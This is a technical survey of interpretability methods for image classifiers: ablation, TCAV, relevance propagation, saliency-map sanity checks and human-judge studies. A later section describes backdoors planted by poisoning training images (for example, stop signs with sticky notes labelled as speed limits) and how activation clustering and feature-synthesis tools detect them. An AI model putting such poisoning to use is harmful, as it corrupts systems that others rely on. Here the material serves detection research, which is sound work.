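Even for a single class, the network may use a unit whose removal has little effect. Suppose "ski resort" leads the next class by 1.5 points for some photograph, and two snow units each add 1 point to that lead. Removing either unit reduces the lead to 0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both reduces it to −0.5 and changes the answer. Someone who removed only one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on snow.

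Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. In AlexNet, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40. Removing random units had a negligible effect. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units stored some of the same features, and that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

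Redundancy also affects recent models. MambaVision is a vision network in which some blocks use parameters that change with the input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) froze these parameters so that they no longer depended on the image. Freezing them in one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 percentage points, but freezing them in all the blocks at once did between a fifth and a third as much damage as disabling the blocks entirely. Whether a change appeared harmful or beneficial could also depend on the measure used. In two of the blocks, 16 of 18 ways of freezing the parameters lowered accuracy but raised the probability of the correct class.

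### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation shows what a finished network depends on, but not whether it had to turn out that way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with an extra term in the loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\bar{s}$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average class selectivity of the units. Training minimises the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it. They trained 20 copies of each network for every setting.

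ResNet-18 reached 51.57 per cent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with an average selectivity of 0.35 when $\alpha$ was zero. Penalizing selectivity with $\alpha=-1$ reduced it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60 per cent. Accuracy returned to its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and fell below that level when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20's selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2 per cent loss. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25 per cent on Tiny ImageNet at the strongest setting.

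A network could satisfy the selectivity penalty and still keep its selective features by rotating them so that they no longer line up with single units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity in the layer as a whole. The maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which is unsurprising because the class scores are weighted sums of the last layer's units, and an accurate classifier needs those sums to separate the classes.

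The experiment is strong evidence that a convolutional network can work without highly selective units. It doesn't show that these units are unused in a network that has them, since the penalty produces a different network. AlexNet would still rely on its bed unit even if another AlexNet could work without one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading line of research.

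Class selectivity, though, is the wrong quantity for most explanations. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A unit that responds equally to all six animals and never to vehicles has a selectivity of only 0.29, even though it is easy to name. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they had not measured selectivity for features, so their results could not show whether a unit that detects fur or wheels matters.

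### Testing a concept as a direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed "testing with concept activation vectors" (TCAV), a test for concepts that no single unit represents. The user collects pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in a chosen layer. The concept vector $v$ has length one, is perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, and points towards the concept pictures.

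The next step is to calculate how fast the score of a class would rise if a picture's activations moved a tiny distance along $v$:

$$D(x)=\nabla s_c(a)\cdot v$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activations for picture $x$, and $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ as a function of those activations. The TCAV score is the share of pictures of class $c$ for which $D$ is positive.

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, the concept vector for stripes is (0.8, 0.6), and the later layers compute the score for "zebra" as

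$$s=a_1-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_2-2)$$

| Zebra picture | Activations | Gradient | Derivative along $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| B | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| C | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| D | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −1.0 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score ignores the size of the derivatives. If those for A, B and C were each 0.008, the score would still be 0.75, although the only sizeable effect would be negative. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the derivatives, which gives 0.35 in the original example and −0.24 in the altered one.

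Counting signs is least informative in the layer just before the class scores. Each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so its gradient is the same for every picture, and the TCAV score for any concept vector must be 0 or 1.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. They repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and use a two-sided t-test to compare the TCAV scores with 0.5. They also halve the usual significance threshold to correct for multiple tests. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the concept "dotted" had a high score for "zebra" but failed the test. Of the concepts that passed, "striped" was the most important.

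With 500 runs, however, even a very small effect can pass the significance test. If the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the t-statistic is about 3.4, which is highly significant. All the runs also share the same concept pictures. If most of the striped pictures show fabric, the vector may partly stand for fabric, and more runs will not reveal this.

Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra". Using only 30 pictures per concept, they also found that arms mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. They then applied TCAV to a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher level had a relatively high TCAV score for level 1. The classifier often graded level 1 cases as level 2, so the result suggested a possible cause of a known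 error. To confirm this cause, one would have to remove the aneurysm direction and check whether the error became less common.

### A derivative and a measured change

A derivative describes an infinitely small step, but a picture with stripes may differ a great deal from the same picture without them. If the derivative for picture A stayed at 0.8, moving 5 units along the concept vector would raise the zebra score by 4. The move takes the activations from (3, 1) to (7, 4) and actually lowers the score from 3 to 1, because the second unit passes the value at which it starts to count against "zebra".

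The derivative also measures the effect of adding more of a concept, which can differ from the effect of the amount already there. A classifier may rely on stripes but have a derivative near zero, because the stripes already in the image have raised its score about as far as they can.

Removing a direction answers the second question more directly. The standard calculation subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the vector:

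$$a'=a-(a\cdot v)\,v$$

For picture A, $a\cdot v$ is 3, and the result is (0.6, −0.8). The measured zebra score falls from 3 to 0.6. But a ReLU unit cannot output a negative value, so the later layers receive an activation that no photograph could produce. An ablation is stronger evidence than a derivative if the altered activations remain plausible. Otherwise, a small step along the vector is a useful compromise.

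### Activation and relevance

TCAV gives one result for a whole class. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, rank the units for a single prediction by how much each contributed to it. Their method extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of a class and divides it among the units of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If unit $i$ adds $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$ to the input of unit $j$, and the total input is $z_j$, then unit $i$ receives the share

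$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

of unit $j$'s relevance $R_j$. Its own relevance is the sum of its shares from all the units it feeds.

Suppose three units feed a class score directly:

| Unit | Activation | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 4 | −1 | −4 |
| Wheels | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The relevances add up to the score of 2. Water has the highest activation, followed by grass and then wheels, but wheels have the highest relevance. Water contributes nothing to the score, and grass lowers it.

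Concept relevance propagation adds a filter to the backward pass that keeps only the relevance of one chosen unit. This produces a saliency map of that unit's contribution to the prediction. The map can show, for example, that a unit for red spots contributed to a bird's classification and that the red was on the bird's head.

Achtibat and colleagues found four units in one late layer of a VGG-16 classifier that all respond to buttons. Their activations are similar enough that a clustering method groups them together, but their relevance for two test pictures was quite different.

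| Unit | Typical pictures | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

Unit 446, instead, is highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who saw only the activations might group all four units under one "button" concept and miss the distinction between a remote control and a laptop.

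Relevance can also change how a unit is labeled. Achtibat and colleagues label a unit using the pictures for which it is most relevant, instead of those that activate it most. In an earlier layer of VGG-16, several units respond to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The pictures that activated these units most suggested the label "white strokes", and the pictures with the highest relevance narrowed this to white strokes in written characters. One of the units was also relevant for "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose pictures had similar watermarks, and for a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting this unit to stop the network from relying on watermarks might therefore make the network worse at recognizing pumas.

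Relevance is still a calculation, and the result depends partly on the rule chosen to divide it among units. If contributions of 6 and −5.99 nearly cancel, the total is 0.01 and the shares are 600 and −599 times the relevance of the unit above. Researchers use modified rules to limit such extremes. A prediction also may not need a unit with high relevance. Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 most relevant watermark units to zero one after another and concluded that the watermark had helped the network but was not decisive, because the network could also recognise the safe by other features. They tested this on a single photograph. Ablation could also test a prediction based on the table of buttons, that setting unit 357 to zero should raise the score for "remote control".

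### Interventions on vision transformers

The 2018 dispute was about channels in convolutional networks, and it does not apply directly to transformers. *IRIS* (2026) points out that a transformer has no straightforward equivalent of the individual units for which selectivity is defined. It measures how selective three sets of directions are for line orientation. Other researchers choose one kind of component to remove.

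Attention heads are a popular target for interventions. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a version of CLIP and tested how well the model matched pictures with text. Removing some heads improved the results, by up to 1.2 per cent for a single head, and removing all the harmful heads together improved them further. Ranking heads by how much accuracy drops without them would put these harmful heads last, but an explanation of a prediction should include them because they affect the output.

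*I Walk the Line* (2026) removed heads that seem to follow continuous contours by replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads. It calls the results positive but somewhat preliminary. It measured the damage by how well a separate classifier could identify objects from a later layer, so it tests what that layer encodes rather than the network's own output.

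Removing thousands of hidden units one by one takes a long time, and *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) uses an estimate instead. For each class, it selects the 50 hidden units in the last block with the largest value of

$$\left|\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_u}\,(a_u-\bar a_u)\right|$$

which approximates the effect of replacing unit $u$'s activation with its average $\bar a_u$. This is a derivative again, with the same weakness. For zebra picture D, suppose the second unit's average is 1. The estimate is 3 × 2 = 6, but the replacement changes the score only from −2 to 1, a difference of 3. The estimate is useful for choosing which units to test, as long as somebody then removes them and measures the result.

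*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to extract two sets of features from the transformer ViT-B, one from its units' activations and one from the units' contributions to the output. For each of ten classes, it ablated the feature in each set that correlated most with the class, to increasing degrees, and compared the damage to that class with the damage to a randomly chosen one. In the hidden units of the later layers, ablating contribution features did significantly more selective damage than ablating activation features. The test used only ten pictures per class, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

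## Tests with a planted answer, for saliency maps and for activations

Ablation measures how much a classifier depends on a unit already picked out, but not whether an explanation would have led a person to the right unit or the right part of the picture. To test that, researchers need a classifier whose reasons they already know, and the practical way to get one is to build the reason in. For example, they can paste a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of young children and train a network to estimate age. If adding the tag to an older patient's X-ray changes the answer to "young child", the network relies on the tag, and the researchers can check whether an explanation method reveals it.

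A network with random weights also provides a test with a known answer, because it has learned nothing. If a saliency map looks the same for this network as for a trained one, the map can't explain what the trained network learned.

### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training set. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures. The tests covered Inception v3 on ImageNet and small networks on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

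Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed substantially in both tests. GradCAM weights the grids of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and adds them up. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were random. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

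Methods that multiply the gradient by the input are harder to judge. Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the gradient is (2, −1, 3, −2) for the trained network and (−1, 4, −2, 1) for the random one. The products are (0, 0, 3, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 1). If the maps show only the size of each value, both are blank at the first two pixels and brightest at the third, and their rank correlation is 1. If they keep the signs, it is −1.

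Adebayo and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Inception v3. A bird stayed recognisable in the maps after they randomised several blocks of layers, although the signed correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The bird's outline came from the input rather than from anything the network had learned.

Convolution can also produce outlines when the weights are random and untrained. In a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine cells around it are on. Neighbouring pixels in an evenly coloured area have the same on/off pattern, so they have the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the saliency map traces the edge.

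*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation test depend on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it, so their resemblance doesn't show that the method is flawed. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave different maps for a random network.

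Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the weights in some settings, and the test can't rank the two methods. But for an ordinary photograph, the guided backpropagation map would still look much the same for a trained and an untrained network.

Researchers still use the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of its own transformer classifier. Randomizing the weights changed those maps a great deal, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that generated random noise using the weights as a seed would also pass, since any change in the weights would change the noise. The test can rule a method out, but passing it shows only that the map depends on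 the weights.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

To test whether explanations find a specific cause, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. They added each signal to the training pictures of only one class. They then added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85 per cent of those pictures switched to the signal's class. A "normal" network had to stay below 10 per cent for all three signals.

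They compared maps using structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They read values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak resemblance and values above 0.75 as strong. These are some of the results for the tag:

| Comparison | Gradient, hands | Guided backpropagation, hands | Gradient, dogs | Guided backpropagation, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the tag-reliant network with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
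| Map of the normal network with an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Maps of the two networks for pictures without a tag | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

When the picture contained the tag, the saliency maps highlighted it for both the tag-reliant network and the normal one. For dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag better in the normal network, which ignored it. The tag's sharp edges are a likely cause. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the classifier uses the tag.

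An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one. The plain gradient maps of the two networks differ on those pictures, but the engineer has no normal copy of the network to compare with. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. When the signal was a blurred background, all the map methods did badly even on pictures that contained it.

Adebayo and colleagues tested activations with TCAV, which measures how a class score responds when activations move in a concept's direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when given them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the maps. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for ordinary concepts didn't differ significantly between normal and faulty networks, so they wouldn't have alerted someone who hadn't thought to test for the tag.

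They also tested influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction. For a picture with the tag, the faulty network's list contained more tagged training pictures. This helps only if someone inspects a tagged picture and notices the tags in the listed pictures. Otherwise, a list full of pictures from the right class could make the faulty network look more trustworthy.

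In a study by Adebayo and colleagues, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a faulty classifier, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with gradient-based maps, influence functions or TCAV. When the researchers warned people about possible spurious signals, the median with TCAV fell to 2, while the other two stayed at 3. They conclude that only warned TCAV users rejected the faulty classifier. The medians are slightly more favorable to explanations than this conclusion suggests, because unwarned people with maps or TCAV gave normal classifiers a median rating of 4 and faulty ones 3.

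*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to this study, claiming in its subtitle that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations after all. It proposes a way to score every type of explanation on that task.

### Shortcuts found by grouping saliency maps

A person who looks at maps one at a time can easily miss a pattern that affects a fraction of a class. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) therefore computed a relevance map for every picture of a class and grouped the maps by similarity. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels.

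One of their classifiers, an older type that isn't a deep network, was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. Its maps for "horse" fell into four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two on a source tag in the corner, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

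Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network trained on the same data, but grouping the network's maps revealed another shortcut. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

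Nobody had planted either shortcut. The researchers had already found the source tag by inspecting individual maps, but they found the padding only by grouping the maps. Exposing a cause that nobody suspected is much stronger evidence for saliency maps than highlighting a planted tag, and the edits confirm that the classifiers used what the maps showed. The approach works only if the shortcut appears often enough in the dataset to form a group and a person recognises that a group of maps with bright corners is a problem.

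### An atlas of coded activation patterns

Activations can be grouped in the same way as maps. *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (Stano, Benesova and Marták, 2020) describes a method to help doctors who use a classifier for brain scans. Beside each prediction, the method shows labelled scans that the network processed in a similar way.

They begin by running the training scans of one class through the network and drawing a histogram of activations for each neuron in selected layers. "Neuron" here means a single cell of a channel's grid. The histograms they examined had at most two peaks, so they approximate each one with a mixture of two Gaussian bell curves:

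$$p(a)=w_1\,\mathcal N(a;\mu_1,\sigma_1^2)+w_2\,\mathcal N(a;\mu_2,\sigma_2^2)$$

Six numbers now describe each neuron's usual behaviour: a weight, a mean and a variance for each curve. The next step turns a scan into a binary code with two bits per neuron. Bit $t$ is 1 if

$$\mu_t-\sigma_t^2\le a\le\mu_t+\sigma_t^2$$

and the peak of curve $t$ is high enough compared with the average peak over all neurons. Otherwise, the bit is 0. If the curves have means of 0 and 2 and variances of 0.25, an activation of 0.1 gives the bits 1 and 0, an activation of 2.1 gives 0 and 1, and an activation of 1 gives 0 and 0.

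The codes of all labelled scans form an atlas. To explain a prediction, the method retrieves the atlas scans of the same class whose codes have the smallest Hamming distance from the new scan's code. The Hamming distance is the number of bits in which two codes differ. For example, a new scan with the code 1001 is closer to a scan with the code 1000 (one bit differs) than to one with the code 0101 (two bits differ).

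The code is flawed because it measures the width of each curve by its variance rather than its standard deviation. For a curve with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, an activation of 2.4 lies outside the interval from 1.75 to 2.25. Rescaling the unit by 10 doesn't change the classifier, but it raises the mean to 20, the variance to 25 and the activation to 24, which lies inside the interval from −5 to 45. The bit changes from 0 to 1, unless the flatter curve fails the peak test. With standard deviations, the activation would lie inside the interval both before and after rescaling.

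To test the method on classes with known subgroups, Stano and colleagues took scans of people without cognitive problems, 361 per class, and added an artificial texture to one brain area in each scan. In the easier version, one class had either a chessboard pattern in a frontal area or spheres in a temporal area. The other class had the same two textures in two other areas, so only location distinguished the classes. The harder version added two striped patterns and had four subgroups per class.

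They trained a network with six convolutional layers on the class labels only, without telling it the subgroups. It classified 99.3 per cent of the 145 test scans correctly in both versions. They then scored how often the retrieved scans came from the new scan's subgroup:

$$P=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{match}_i}{2^i}$$

Here $\text{match}_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th nearest scan belongs to the same subgroup and 0 if it doesn't. The nearest scan counts for half the score. If the subgroups are equally large, random retrieval gives just under 0.5 with two subgroups and just under 0.25 with four.

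| Subgroups per class | Layer used for the code | Score, class 0 | Score, class 1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Fourth | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Sixth | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Second | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Fourth | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Sixth | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

Every score is well above chance, so the activations preserve subgroups that the labels didn't distinguish. The paper's ± figures can't be used to judge how much individual scans vary. It gives ±0.310 for the first average, but scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.94 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.23.

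Deeper layers helped only in the harder version. In the easier version, with two subgroups, the second layer did as well as the sixth, so comparing the scans directly, without a network, might have worked too. Another useful control would have been a copy of the network with random weights, and later work on sparse autoencoders includes controls of this kind. Without these controls, the easier test shows that the codes retain an obvious texture, but not that they reveal anything the network learned.

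Stano and colleagues think the scores were lower in the harder version because the network itself processed some subgroups alike. Their evidence is one relevance map per subgroup, each from a single training scan. The textured area had high relevance in three of the eight maps, and they report that subgroups with this pattern formed clearer clusters. But they also describe the clusters in this version as mostly overlapping, with one exception. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to identify the subgroups from the original activations. If it succeeded, that would show that the activations contained the information needed to tell the subgroups apart and that the binary code had lost it.

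Without running the comparison, they also assume that grouping relevance maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, would give very similar results. They therefore judge that their method can detect a network's strategies equally well.

### Poisoned training pictures

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, for instance by adding images of stop signs with a sticky note and labelling them as speed limits. The trained network recognises normal signs but classifies any stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit.

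In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned that a network gives a genuine speed-limit sign and a poisoned stop sign the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded the last hidden layer's activations for every training picture and grouped them by class. Within each class, they reduced the activations to ten numbers per picture and split the pictures into two clusters with k-means.

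The algorithm returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so a further test is needed to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new network without a suspect cluster and use it to classify the removed pictures. If it classifies most of the removed "speed limits" as stop signs, the cluster is poisoned. A quicker test is to compare the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15 per cent poison usually split 85/15.

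On MNIST with 10 per cent of each class poisoned, activation clustering assigned 99.97 per cent of pictures correctly. Clustering the raw pixels assigned only 58.6 per cent correctly, which is worse than calling every picture clean. With a third of each class poisoned, pixel clustering improved to 90.8 per cent but was still less accurate than activation clustering. On traffic signs, activation clustering made no errors. The comparison with raw pixels shows that the network's processing made the poisoned pictures much easier to find. The brain-scan study lacked this kind of control.

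The method also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. They suggest that a poisoned 6 still has activations close to those of a normal 6, because the network must distinguish 6s from the merged class whenever the trigger is absent. The network never has to distinguish 7s from 8s, and these digits were less well separated in their plot.

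This may also explain why the brain-scan codes did worse with four subgroups. Activations reliably separate groups that the classifier must distinguish, but it doesn't need to distinguish subgroups with the same label. A natural shortcut often produces such subgroups, for example horse images with and without a source tag.

Later work found cases where activation clustering fails. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoned and clean pictures don't separate well if the trigger is subtle, such as one altered pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for triggers in unpoisoned networks. Mixing pictures with such triggers into clean ones produced clusters no more distinct than those of clean pictures alone, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed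 ones.

### Trojans as a test for interpretability tools

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 to test which tools help people discover them. For four of the trojans, the trigger was a pasted patch, such as a smiley that led to the answer "bullfrog". For another four it was the style of the whole picture, such as wood grain, and for the last four it was an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork that led to "cicada". The patch triggers worked on 92 to 98 per cent of validation pictures, and the object triggers on 31 to 43 per cent.

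They tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that contained the patches, in this network and in a VGG-19, and measured each map's correlation with a mask of the patch. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records the change in the output, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. The measure is strict, because if the network responded only to the smiley's eyes and mouth, a map that marked only those would still lose points for missing the rest of the patch. Even so, a useful map should beat an edge detector, which ignores the network.

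Saliency maps need a picture that already contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that generate or search for images likely to produce the target class. For each method, 100 people saw ten of its images per trojan and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent correct answers. No method averaged above 50 per cent, and none helped people find the style triggers.

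Some of the nine methods visualised internal units. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the layer before the class scores and chose the ten units for which this most raised the target class's score on validation pictures. They then generated an image that strongly activated each chosen unit. These images helped people less than images generated for the class score itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together usually recognise a trigger, and that many of the chosen units contributed little to recognising it.

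The choice of pictures may also have contributed. In this layer, doubling a unit's activation adds its average contribution, $w_{ck}\,\bar a_k$, to the class score. A unit that responds to forks contributes little on average if few validation pictures contain forks, and the researchers had deliberately chosen objects that aren't ImageNet classes. The selection therefore favours units for normal cicada features over the fork unit. This is another case where an explanation leaves out a feature because the probe dataset lacks it.

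Activations were more useful for searching real images. SNAFUE first generates artificial patches that push the network towards a class. It then searches 265,457 natural image patches for ones that produce similar activation patterns in the same layer, and pastes the best candidates into other images to test whether the network's classification changes. It was among the best of the nine methods. Unlike the unit visualisations, it uses the whole layer and checks its candidates with an intervention.

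*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports other researchers' results on the same network. One entry beat the previous best of 49 per cent in the multiple-choice test. The competition also asked for the triggers of four secret trojans. Two of the five entries found all four triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. One of the two was *TextCAVs* (2024), a version of TCAV that needs no example pictures. It trains a linear layer to translate CLIP's vector for a word into a direction in the classifier's activations, so a user can test any concept by typing its name.

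*TextCAVs* ranked concepts by how much more they affected a class in the trojaned network than in a normal ImageNet network. The other entry that found all four triggers, a patch generator, also used differences between a trojaned and a clean network. Having a clean network to compare against is a considerable advantage. A hospital whose classifier has learned to rely on a tag doesn't usually have a second classifier known to ignore it. Entrants also knew which classes to examine, because the organisers kept only the triggers secret.

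### Whether activations did better, and whether planted causes are realistic

Two of these studies tested both saliency maps and activation-based tools on the same planted causes. Casper and colleagues scored the maps on marking a patch in a picture that contained it, but scored the unit visualisations and SNAFUE on helping people name the trigger, so the results don't show which did better. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the maps, but someone had to name the signal first, whereas a map could highlight the tag without this step. Both failed on the blurred background. These results give activations a modest advantage when a person wants to check a specific suspicion, but none when the cause is unknown.

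Activation clustering and the brain-scan atlas work without a named concept, but neither study compared its results with grouped saliency maps. Grouping saliency maps exposed the aeroplane padding, which nobody had planted or suspected. Both approaches succeed by comparing many pictures at once, and the existing tests don't show that comparing activations works better than comparing saliency maps. Grouped activations also leave more work afterwards, because a person must guess what the pictures in a cluster share, whereas a saliency map highlights the corner with the tag.

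Planted causes can also be stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as faulty only if the planted signal changed its answer more than 85 per cent of the time. Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to be strong associations and may be much easier to find than real faults. Their object triggers are closer to natural shortcuts, because the objects are part of ordinary scenes and often fail to change the answer.

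*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the training data. So in principle, a planted cause can be a good stand-in for a natural one. But their detection method assumes the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and a natural shortcut may not be. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture classifier that relied on the type of scanner. Scanner type is probably more like their blurred background, which every method struggled with, than like a tag in the corner.

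A method that misses a strong, visible tag is unlikely to find a weaker one, so failures on these tests count for more than successes. Success with a tag or a sticky note is good evidence only that a method can find causes that are similarly strong and easy to see. All the networks with planted causes were convolutional, so these experiments don't show how well either approach would work on a vision transformer.

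## Experiments with human judges

Someone who has seen a unit's top pictures may feel sure what the unit responds to and still be wrong. Agreement between people doesn't prove them right, since the eight practitioners who gave similar titles to Bäuerle and colleagues' groups could all have made the same mistake. A stricter test is to have people predict how the unit will respond to new pictures and count how often they are right.

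### Choosing between two pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed such a test for units inside a network. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine pictures that activate a unit very strongly, and on the other, nine that activate it very weakly. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, and the participant picks the one they think activates the unit more. Guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, so scores tend to overstate how often participants know the answer. Someone who knows it in 60 per cent of trials and guesses in the rest will score 80 per cent on average.

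The units were channels of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. In some trials the reference pictures were ImageNet photographs, and in others they were synthetic images optimised to maximise the channel's average activation.

| Experiment | Reference pictures per trial | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 people) | 9 strong, 9 weak | 92% | 82% |
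| Second (23 people) | 9 strong, 9 weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second (23 people) | 1 strong | 73% | 64% |

Participants performed close to chance without reference pictures. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that they helped participants more than synthetic images did. The result for photographs hardly changed between the experiments, but the result for synthetic images fell by ten points. The reported margins of about four points each can't explain that drop, so the result for synthetic images seems to depend on the participants or on the units tested.

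Photographs may outscore synthetic images partly because they show context. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably show birds, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. The viewer could still choose correctly in the two-picture test, because the correct answer will probably also be a photograph of a bird. A synthetic image of nothing but feathers would explain the unit more accurately but might lead to a lower score.

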